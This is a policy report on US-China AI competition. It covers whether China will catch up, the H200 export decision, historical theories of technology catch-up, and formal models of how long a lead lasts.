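# Will a Rival Catch Up? Assumptions About Technology Gaps in Planning for AI Competition

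## What it means to assume that a rival will catch up

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and American systems have so far been ahead. Anyone who plans for competition between the two countries has to assume something about whether China will catch up, stay behind or take the lead. Export rules, defence plans, and proposals for treaties or for slowing AI down all rest on such an assumption, though it is not always stated.

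The question applies to any pair of rivals, so this report calls the state (or its developers) with the most capable AI the *leader* and the rival behind it the *follower*. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. This loosened the *export controls* (legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or other technology to a rival) that the Biden administration had imposed in 2022. The H200 came out in 2024 and was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it had almost six times the power of the H20, the strongest chip Nvidia could sell to China until then, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US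 export policy* (2026) reports that only approved customers could buy the H200 and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. A formal rule followed in January, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Whether the sale was wise depends on how soon Chinese firms, Huawei above all, can make such chips themselves and in quantity. If that is soon, a ban delays China only briefly, costs Nvidia its Chinese revenue and leaves Huawei a home market free of foreign competition. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued along these lines, and in 2025 he put Huawei at most two years behind American chip designs, as Tom's Hardware reported. He concluded that the US should withhold its newest chips but compete with Huawei for market share using older ones, according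 to Lowe (2025) in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. Just Security describes a further hope that Chinese developers who learn Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, by building on its chips will find it hard to leave.

Now suppose Huawei cannot catch up soon. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it is "virtually impossible" for the company to close the gap with Nvidia, because even if it made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. If so, every H200 that reaches China adds to the country's *compute* (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) rather than replacing a chip China would have made anyway. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted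 H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending partly on how many chips China bought.

People who agree that a rival will catch up can still disagree about whether to sell to it. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded when the H200 news broke, also expected Huawei to catch up eventually, but they drew the opposite conclusion from Sacks. They argued that Chinese companies will switch to Huawei's chips within days or weeks once those chips are good enough, so the sales would create no lasting dependence. And someone convinced that Chinese laboratories would trail even with a large supply of H200s could sell them without much worry. The answer depends on when the rival catches up. A ban denies China roughly one year of extra compute if Huawei is a year away from matching the H200 in volume, and six years' worth if it is six years away. AI Frontiers' *The Right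 Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a rule meant to avoid guessing the date. It would allow sales only of chips that match what China already makes in commercial quantities, so that the limit rises with China's actual progress.

Chinese planners have the same problem from the other side. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp, which wants the best available chips now so that AI development doesn't suffer. But buying them weakens the market for domestic chips. Within a week of the announcement, Sacks complained that China was turning the H200 down, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Nvidia did later sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, in the third quarter of 2026, but then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling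 AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

"China is six months behind" can mean several things, and plans go wrong when their authors mix them up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic study of agreements to pause AI, separates three measures:

- The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the leader's and the follower's best systems at one moment.
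- The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.
- The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

An invented example shows how much these measures of a gap can differ. The leader's ability is 100 points and the follower's is 70, so the capability gap is 30 points. Both gain five points a month, and the leader passed 70 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months. But only one of the follower's five monthly points comes from its own research. The other four come from *diffusion*, the spread of know-how from leader to follower through published papers, departing employees, imitation and theft.

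Once the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower has less left to learn from it, so diffusion slows. When half the gap is closed, diffusion supplies two points a month instead of four, and near the end the follower gains little beyond the one point a month it makes on its own. It closes the first fifteen points in just under four months and the last fifteen in more than eight. The catch-up time is therefore about twelve months, twice the calendar lag.

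If the leader had kept going, the follower would have reached 100 in only six months, because it could also have learned from the leader's newer models. A government that wants to know when its rival will have something like today's best model should therefore use the estimate that assumes the leader keeps going, and one that is considering a pause should use the estimate that assumes the leader has stopped.

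Gan's own scenario uses the same figures of six and twelve months, which were not measured but taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan worked backwards from them to calculate that diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The catch-up time depends heavily on the follower's compute. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Knowing only the calendar lag therefore gives a planner little idea of how long a pause would be safe.

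The backward-looking gap remains popular because it is the easiest to observe, requiring only past test results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, the time until the follower reaches the leader's current best. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up AI research.

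### Behind in what?

A follower can also trail in one area and lead in another. At least four areas matter for AI: models, chips and compute, adoption in the economy, and military use.

In a 2025 interview, Sacks said Chinese models were only months behind and Chinese chip designs up to two years behind. The chip figure depends on what one counts. The Institute for Progress reads Huawei's published plans as containing no match for Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027, about three years after the H200 came out. A matching design is also of limited use if factories can make only a few chips. McGuire is among the most pessimistic about Huawei, but he judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in every other ingredient of AI: data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

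The layers affect each other. A country with more chips can build better products, earn more from them and put the money back into research, so the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a compute advantage as having compounding returns. But Chinese developers can keep advancing with weaker chips, according to Kyle Chan, a China specialist who appears in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever perform as well as Nvidia's, though he thinks developers can make progress by connecting larger numbers of them and by making models that need less computing.

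*Adoption* is the spread of AI's use through an economy or an army. (Many authors also call this diffusion, a word used for the spread of know-how between rivals too.) The country that is behind at the frontier may well be ahead in adoption. Chan expects faster innovation in China in robots and autonomous vehicles because China has both the parts suppliers and the factories to test the machines in. Chinese companies also publish many *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. R. David Edelman, the other guest on the Brookings programme, said that American companies privately admit to using these models, uneasily, at about 5% of the cost of the American alternatives. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two governments as holding different theories of how the competition is won, with Washington emphasising frontier capability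 and Beijing emphasising deployment at scale.

The gap in military use can differ from the gap in model quality. An army with slightly worse models may field them sooner, and one narrow ability may matter more than general quality. Chan singles out cyber operations as an area where the United States should keep a lead, because if China developed the capability first, it could try its models on American defences.

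"China will catch up" and "China cannot catch up" may therefore both be true, if the first claim is about AI models and the second is about chips and holds only for some years.

### From permanent inferiority to overtaking

For any one layer, the possible assumptions run from a gap that never closes to one that reverses.

| Assumption | What happens to the follower | A plan that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
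| Permanent inferiority | It never reaches a level at which it can challenge the leader | Winning the race once and for all |
| A defended lead | It stays behind while the leader keeps up its controls, secrecy and spending | Open-ended export controls |
| Steady following | It reaches each level a fixed time after the leader | Exploiting each new ability before the rival has it |
| Parity | It comes close enough that neither side has a lead large or long enough to exploit | Arms control between equals |
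| Overtaking | It becomes the leader | Insurance against coming second |

Hardly anyone explicitly defends permanent inferiority. McGuire's "virtually impossible" comes close, but it covers only one company's chips up to 2027, and McGuire attributes the gap mainly to export controls, which makes the lead a defended one. Chan's "ever" applies only to single chips. Yet much policy talk depends on permanent inferiority or something very near it. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on Nvidia in December 2026 by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A race has a winner only if it has a finish line. If the follower has equally good systems six months later, the leader has gained only a six-month head start.

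Two ideas could explain why a rival might never catch up. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. If this happens fast enough, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, which the leader could use to stop the follower from ever catching up. Someone who doubts both ideas needs another reason to think that a large, determined state will stay behind for good.

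The defended lead has been closer to actual American policy. From 2022 the aim was "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes in its analysis of the H200 decision. Such a lead depends on its defences. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained of Chinese access to advanced chips through smuggling and remote use, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). Models' abilities can also leak through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the same abilities. scaling01 notes that Anthropic, an American developer, has repeatedly traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories.

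Steady following is ambiguous because the gap can be measured in time or in capability. In the invented example, suppose the leader doubles its speed to ten points a month while the follower stays exactly six months behind. The capability gap grows from 30 points to 60. Whether the follower is still keeping up depends on what the extra points let the leader do.

Assumptions of this kind also shape how rivals treat each other. *Realism* is the school of international relations that explains state behaviour by the search for power and security where no authority stands above states. It suggests that a follower that expects to stay behind permanently, or a leader that expects to fall behind, may have a motive for *preventive action*, meaning war, sabotage or other coercion now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Deterrence* works against this by discouraging an attack with the threat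 of a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. A large enough lead in AI might weaken the other side's ability to respond, while parity would probably leave both sides with a credible threat.

### How long a lead has to last

Few plans need a permanent lead. An opinion piece in The Sunday Guardian defends export controls as a way to slow a rival for long enough to serve certain ends, not to freeze its progress indefinitely. Gan's condition for "keeping the lead" also has an end point. The leader must stay ahead only until it reaches a final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

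Whether a lead is long enough depends on how long the planned work takes. Suppose the leader's newest model is very good at finding flaws in software, and the same invented follower will have a similar model in six months if both keep going. The leader wants banks and power companies to fix the flaws in their software before then. If the repairs take four months, the lead is long enough, and a permanent lead would add nothing to the plan. If they take two years, the plan fails even though the leader stays ahead the whole time.

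Or suppose the leader considers *pacing*, deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than it could, and halts development completely to work on safety. The halt could last at most twelve months before the follower drew level. After nine months, the leader would still be ahead, but by only about four of the original thirty points, and it would have about three months left in which to restart. A plan for a generation of military superiority, however, would be justified only if the follower remained permanently inferior or the lead were very well defended.

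Planners rarely know either length. Nobody can say with confidence how many months the safety work would take or when Huawei's factories will improve. But asking for both still makes the H200 dispute easier to work through. McGuire estimates that selling China three million of the chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If so, refusing to sell them would gain two or three years, which is plenty for repairing software but very little for holding back a military rival.

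## Theories of why technology gaps close or persist

Long before people worried about AI, economists and political scientists were arguing about why only some followers close a technology gap. Each of their theories relies on a mechanism that may or may not operate in AI.

### Borrowing what others paid to invent

The classic argument that technology gaps close comes from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who studied how continental Europe and Russia industrialised after Britain. Britain had to invent its methods, while the latecomers could choose from a large stock of existing inventions, avoid the failures and install the newest machines at once, with fewer owners of old machines to object. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron concluded that backward countries industrialise at a different speed and in a different way from the pioneers. The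 first of his more specific propositions, as listed by the economist Steven Barsby, is that the more backward a country was at the start of its "great spurt", the faster its manufacturing then grew.

Borrowing technology still takes money and skill, which backward countries lack. Gerschenkron argued that other institutions could make up for these shortages. In Russia, the state did much of what private investors had done in Britain. *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003) describes state action as a substitute for missing capital, skills and technology.

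Moses Abramovitz, an American economist, set out the mechanism more exactly in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader and a follower each replace a ten-year-old machine with the best one available. The leader's old machine was the best available when it was new, so the leader gains ten years of technical progress. The follower's was already fifteen years out of date when it was installed, so the follower gains twenty-five years. The follower's gains shrink as it approaches the leader, so catching up tends to slow. Gan's model of AI diffusion has the same property.

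A country needs more than backwardness to catch up. Countries usually fall behind for a reason, and that reason can still hold them back when better machines go on sale. Abramovitz used the term *social capability* for what a country needs in order to exploit borrowed technology: education, experience of running large firms, banks that can raise money on a large scale, and openness to new companies and products. The Soviet Union, for example, could borrow technology "off-the-peg", as *Technology and the transformation of the Soviet economy* (Lewis, 2012) puts it, but its lagging economy could not easily absorb it. The trouble with this explanation, Abramovitz admitted, is that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it".

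He tested the catch-up idea on output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The countries' productivity ranking in 1870 was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by growth over the next 109 years (a rank correlation of −0.97, where −1 is a perfect reversal). The followers' productivity levels also converged, with the standard deviation falling from 50% of the average to 15%. But all 16 countries had industrialised successfully by 1979, so the sample leaves out countries that failed to. The followers had also mostly converged on each other, and on average they made no net gain on the United States over the whole period.

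For AI, that last finding may matter more than the correlation. Abramovitz attributed it to the world wars, the followers' late start in education and large-scale business, and the kind of technology that was advancing. That technology favored countries with large markets and plenty of capital and raw materials, because it relied on mass production, and the United States had all three, including the largest market. A follower can therefore have the necessary skills and still be unable to use the leader's methods at the leader's scale.

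The simple form of the theory doesn't account for overtaking, since the follower approaches the leader without passing it. Yet the United States had itself overtaken Britain. Abramovitz allowed for this by supposing that a follower's institutions may improve as it catches up, while the leader's may have become fixed around older methods.

### Copying out of fear

Firms borrow technology because it is profitable. States have another motive, security, which is central to Kenneth Waltz's version of realism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so a state with inferior weapons risks defeat. Each state therefore watches its rivals and copies what has worked best, and over time the great powers' weapons come to look alike.

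Robert Gilpin, another realist, described a slower process in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state becomes dominant partly because it has better military and economic techniques. Other states learn these techniques by trading with it, fighting it and observing it. The dominant state keeps paying to defend its position as the advantage that made it affordable shrinks.

Waltz gives a reason why states try to copy, and Gilpin gives a reason to expect that they eventually succeed. Neither says when states will succeed, which a planner needs to know, or how a state that wants a weapon learns to make it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli criticize their field for assuming that states that want to imitate will succeed. They ask why any state would pay to invent if copying were so easy.

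### Why stolen plans are not enough

One theory of why technology gaps persist starts from complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Because the components have to work together, the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of components.

As a result, a state now needs far more before it can begin copying foreign technology. During the First World War, car manufacturers could switch to making aircraft and tanks with the factories and know-how they already had. Today a state needs specialised laboratories, test facilities, machine tools and experienced workers to make use of a foreign design. Soviet spies obtained information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

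The know-how has also become harder to pass on. Much of it is *tacit*, meaning that engineers learn it through trial and error and cannot fully write it down. No single person has all of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could take only a fragment to a rival. Even the inventor can lose such knowledge. In the 1980s, the United States made a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank. When it needed more, it had few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Making it again took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

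In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli says a stolen blueprint may leave out details such as impurities in turbine blades, the chemistry of rubber seals and the exact tightness of fasteners, any of which can ruin an aircraft. He and Andrea Gilli most often hear the objection that a sufficiently determined state will find a way. Mauro replies that some production techniques take long experience to master, however much a government wants them.

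### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli tested the theory on two cases. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship of 1906, made all existing battleships obsolete, and Germany set out to match it. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, entered service in 2005, and China tried to match it with the J-20.

They picked cases that should favor the conventional view. China's economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88% between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China also bought foreign engines to study and obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Germany had limited access to British technology and made poor use of it. Its navy had known about the new type of battleship since 1903, but its shipyards kept developing obsolete designs until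 late 1905.

Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. By 1910–11 its companies were making modern turbines without foreign help, and six inches of German armour plate were about as effective as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned the J-20 in 2017. The aircraft was easier to detect from the sides and rear than the F-22, and its engines were too weak to sustain supersonic flight efficiently. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but one of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. Imitation saved little money or time. A J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22, and each programme took roughly twenty years.

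Comparing "three to five years" with "more than twenty" is a bit unfair to China, because the German period starts when the British ship appeared and the Chinese one starts with China's own programme. If the Chinese period instead starts when the F-22 entered service, it had reached 14 years by 2019, and China had still not matched the aircraft. That is still about three to five times as long as Germany took.

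Robert Farley, a military analyst, argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that precision-guided weapons are a better modern counterpart to the Dreadnought than stealth is, because the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He wrote that China seems to have mastered precision-guided weapons more effectively than stealth. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and used new components, while the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. They added that the growth in complexity over 150 years matters more than such differences between types of innovation.

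That is a reasonable defence of the pairing, but it doesn't answer Farley's broader point that the difficulty of copying depends on the technology as well as the century. Many industrialised countries, for example, can make cruise and ballistic missiles. Farley also notes that the theory leaves out export controls and patents, which slow followers, and the arms trade, which helps them. Some of China's trouble may therefore have come from other countries' laws rather than from complexity.

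Two cases cannot establish a trend over 150 years, and the evidence on fighters ends in early 2019. The evidence supports the claim that catching up in this technology is slow and expensive. Gilli and Gilli claim no more than that, and they say explicitly that China is not bound to fail.

### Having a technology and using it

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits spreads to whoever can pay for it. Flexible organisations, even poor ones, are the first to adopt innovations that are cheap but disrupt established careers and training. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies have learned to use them well, and the first to do so kept their advantage for a long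 time.

On this view, a follower could have equally good AI models and still be behind because its army cannot change how it trains and commands. But organisational capacity is hard to measure. Gilli and Gilli tested the theory on suicide bombing, and according to their reply on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Horowitz objected that group size was the wrong measure of organisational capacity.

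Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). His argument concerns *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. Inventing one adds little to national power until many industries use it. To adapt the technology to its own work, each industry needs engineers who understand it. A country that trains large numbers of competent engineers therefore adopts the technology faster than one that concentrates on a few brilliant inventors. Over decades it becomes the more productive country, and its power grows with its economy.

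In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's rise less to its famous cotton mills than to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* presents Japan as a cautionary case. Many Americans in the late twentieth century feared Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics. Japanese productivity kept pace with American productivity in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it heavily.

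If Ding is right, a lead in models matters much less than talk of a race suggests. A follower that trailed by six months but used AI in more factories and offices could gain more than the leader. Ding thinks Washington worries too much about innovations leaking to China and too little about adoption at home. He does not expect China to win by default. In the book, he judged that the United States was better placed to train the necessary engineers, and he doubts that Communist Party direction will get small businesses to use AI.

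Early figures on AI adoption are mixed. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Because China has more people, it still had more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States. The share matters more for Ding's theory because productivity is output per worker, but neither figure measures whether the users produce more. Adoption may be faster in Chinese industry because open-weight models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

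Ding's history is about economic growth over decades, but a lead in AI models could matter sooner. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software is useful within weeks, whatever the rest of the economy is doing. A decisive strategic advantage would make later adoption irrelevant. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter by the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that such an advantage is likely. Wang writes that Chinese laboratories are behind "but not by years", so they would probably follow an American superintelligence closely unless its advantage took effect immediately.

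### Which theory fits AI

Copying closes a gap in AI models far more easily than one in jet fighters. Someone who steals a jet's blueprint still has nearly all the work to do, but a copied model is a finished product that performs as well for the copier as for the owner, provided the copier has the chips to run it. Researchers also publish many of their methods, so latecomers can borrow them, as in Gerschenkron's theory. Abramovitz's condition looks largely met in China, which trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

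But having a copy of today's model is not enough to know how to build the next one. Training at the frontier takes unwritten skill, such as judging which small experiments will still hold at a larger scale and keeping thousands of chips working together. Here the Gillis' argument has some force, though probably less than in aviation. AI engineers can change employers and take much of what they know with them. They also find out quickly whether an idea works, and a failed training run wastes money and time but does not endanger a pilot's life, as a failed test flight can.

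Making chips is much more like making jet engines. It requires extremely precise tools and long experience, and a company that has a good chip design but not the machines to make it faces a problem like the Soviet Union's with propellers. Abramovitz's point about scale applies to large computing clusters. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%. He warns that followers may never catch up if progress keeps requiring vast amounts of computing power, energy and capital, and AI also speeds up its own development. He is referring to countries such as India and Japan, but China would face a milder form of the same problem if its supply of chips stayed far smaller than America's.

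Horowitz's theory and the Gillis' both suggest that an army would find it easier to download an excellent AI model than to put it to military use. Gilli and Gilli expected armed forces to need heavy investment and much trial and error before they could build AI into their weapons.

### What would count against each theory

Some of these theories are hard to refute because their defenders can explain away any counterexample. They can say that a follower that failed to catch up lacked social capability, or that Gilpin's process takes thirty years when a lead has lasted twenty. The observations below are useful only if one decides beforehand how to measure capability, cost and adoption.

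| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Borrowing (Gerschenkron, Abramovitz) | The follower's calendar lag grows for years, although it has skilled people, capital, sufficient scale and access to the leader's methods |
| Copying out of fear (Waltz) | A great power sees a rival gain a clear military advantage from AI, can afford to respond in kind, and does not try |
| Gradual spread (Gilpin) | The leader's technical edge is as large as ever after several decades |
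| Complexity (Gilli and Gilli) | A newcomer with little relevant industry or experience soon matches the leader's best chips or models at a fraction of the cost |
| Money and organisation (Horowitz) | Poor and rigid armed forces use AI effectively before rich and flexible ones do |
| Adoption (Ding) | A country with better models but narrower use gains lastingly in productivity or power over one that uses AI more widely |

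A steady lag of a few months doesn't show whether the follower relies on the leader's discoveries or has enough skill of its own to advance at the same speed. If the leader stopped publishing and blocked other ways of copying, a follower that relied on those discoveries would fall further behind, while one with its own skill would keep up as long as it had enough chips.

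## Formal models of how long a lead lasts

The theories of catching up explain why a follower might close the gap, but they don't predict when. A formal model can produce dates, although their accuracy depends on the model's inputs. Gan's study of agreements to pause AI contains a simple model of a follower trying to catch up with a leader.

### Chasing a leader that has stopped

Each month in this model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, *G*. The follower therefore gains *a* + δ*G* per month.

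Now the leader stops. Each small slice of the gap, dG, takes dG/(a + δG) months to close, and adding up the slices from G down to zero gives the catch-up time T:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from research at the moment the leader stops. In the invented example, with a gap of 30 points and monthly gains of one point from research and four from diffusion, δ is 4/30, or about 13% a month, and u is 4. The formula gives 7.5 × ln 5, or about twelve months.

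The calendar lag of a follower that has been keeping pace is G/(a + δG), in this case 30/5, or six months. The catch-up time is longer because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Dividing it by the lag gives

T/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

which depends on nothing except u. A follower that copies nothing has a u of zero and needs exactly as long as its lag. The more a follower relies on copying, the more its lag understates the time it would need to catch a stopped leader.

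### Where the twelve months come from

Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which allows for a lag of four to eight months. For each lag, only one value of u fits a twelve-month catch-up time. The last column below, calculated from the same formulas, shows the time the follower would need if all copying ended and its own research continued at a constant speed.

| Calendar lag | Catch-up time | u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Catch-up time without diffusion |
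|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% | 30 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

The follower with the shortest lag copies the most because the catch-up time is fixed at twelve months in every row. A follower that is only four months behind, yet would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped, must be copying almost everything from that leader.

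The inputs are judgements, because nobody has measured rivals' progress while a leading developer stopped for a year. If the forecasters had kept the six-month lag but guessed eighteen months instead of twelve, diffusion's share would have been 94% instead of 80%. The 80% figure is therefore not evidence of how much Chinese laboratories copy.

The constant speeds are also a simplification. In Gan's fuller version, compute doubles every six months and better models make research more productive, so the follower's own research accelerates. Diffusion's initial share barely changes, but the 30 months in the table shrink to about 20.

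That version also roughly estimates how much a government could gain by slowing its rival. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. These gains are modest, and Gan leaves out what the measures would cost. In the simple version with a six-month lag, a 10% cut to either copying or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. The follower's own research matters as much as copying, even though it supplies only a fifth of the initial progress, because it supplies most of the progress at the end.

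### When the follower overtakes

Suppose the leader slows down without stopping and gains v points a month. The gap now changes by v − a − δG a month. It stops changing when it reaches

(v − a)/δ

If the invented leader slows from five points a month to three, the gap shrinks from 30 points towards 15 and levels off there. If the leader slows to one point a month, the same speed as the follower's own research, the gap shrinks towards zero but the follower never quite draws level. The follower overtakes only if the leader's speed, v, is below the speed of the follower's own research, a. If the leader slows to half a point a month, for example, it loses its lead after about sixteen and a half months.

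A follower that advances mainly by copying can get very close to the leader without being able to pass it, because there is nothing left to copy once the two are level. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for three years and the follower passes it. The follower then has only its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. After restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

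However, the leader in Gan's model could stay ahead by devoting less than 1% of its compute to research, compared with 50% at full speed. Its lead would then shrink until the follower could close it almost at once. A leader that wanted time to respond to a rival would have to move much faster.

### Whether self-improvement makes a lead permanent

If AI speeds up AI research, the country with the better AI should pull further ahead. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself in a similar way, making the gap increasingly hard to close. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticize racing to build AI as capable as the best human experts. They write that proponents of such a race take the argument further, reasoning that a decisive strategic advantage is close once AI substantially accelerates AI research.

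But a lead can grow in capability without growing in months. Gan's scenario starts when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second, and makes half of that progress in about the last three months. A follower that stayed six months behind throughout would trail by about 6% of the total progress at the start and 71% at the end.

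In the simple model, the follower's lag may change when the leader speeds up. If the hypothetical leader permanently doubles its pace, the three measures of its lead settle as follows.

| Measure | Leader gains 5 points a month | Leader gains 10 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 30 points | 67.5 points |
| Calendar lag | 6 months | 6.75 months |
| Catch-up time if the leader then stops | 12 months | 17 months |

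The capability gap more than doubles, but the follower's lag in months hardly changes. This follower copies more each month as the gap widens, so it would never fall more than 7.5 months (1/δ) behind, even if the leader advanced a hundred times faster.

Anyone who expects a lead, measured in months, to keep growing therefore has to explain why diffusion would weaken. It could weaken if the leader kept its best models to itself, or if the follower lacked the chips to run what it copied. The followers Abramovitz studied often lacked the skills to use technology far ahead of their own. Similarly, a follower that closes 13% of a 30-point gap each month may not be able to close 13% of a 700-point gap.

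### How much faster the leader is

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much a compute advantage speeds up research. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this "may amount to something like" 1.9 times the research speed when both have equally capable models. The speedup is smaller than 3.5 because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

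If neither laboratory learned anything from the other, a 1.9-fold advantage would add almost six months to the follower's calendar lag every year. The lag would grow without limit, even without self-improvement. With diffusion as in the simple model, it would level off.

Parrack's estimate also casts doubt on the twelve-month catch-up time. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so the figure agrees with Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the pace of research. But it implies that the Chinese laboratory's own research runs at 53% of the American pace at equal capability, whereas Gan's follower runs at 13%. Gan also tried stronger followers with the same six-month lag. One at 42% of the leader's pace catches a stopped leader in 7.6 months, and one at 71% does so in 6.0. If Parrack is roughly right about the compute, a planner who counts on twelve months may be overestimating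 the catch-up time by about five months. But the comparison covers only compute, and a Chinese laboratory could be slower or faster for other reasons.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up a leader's research comes from Anthropic, which gave the outside evaluation group METR access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took its staff eleven weeks and included interviews with about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

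The main measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it.

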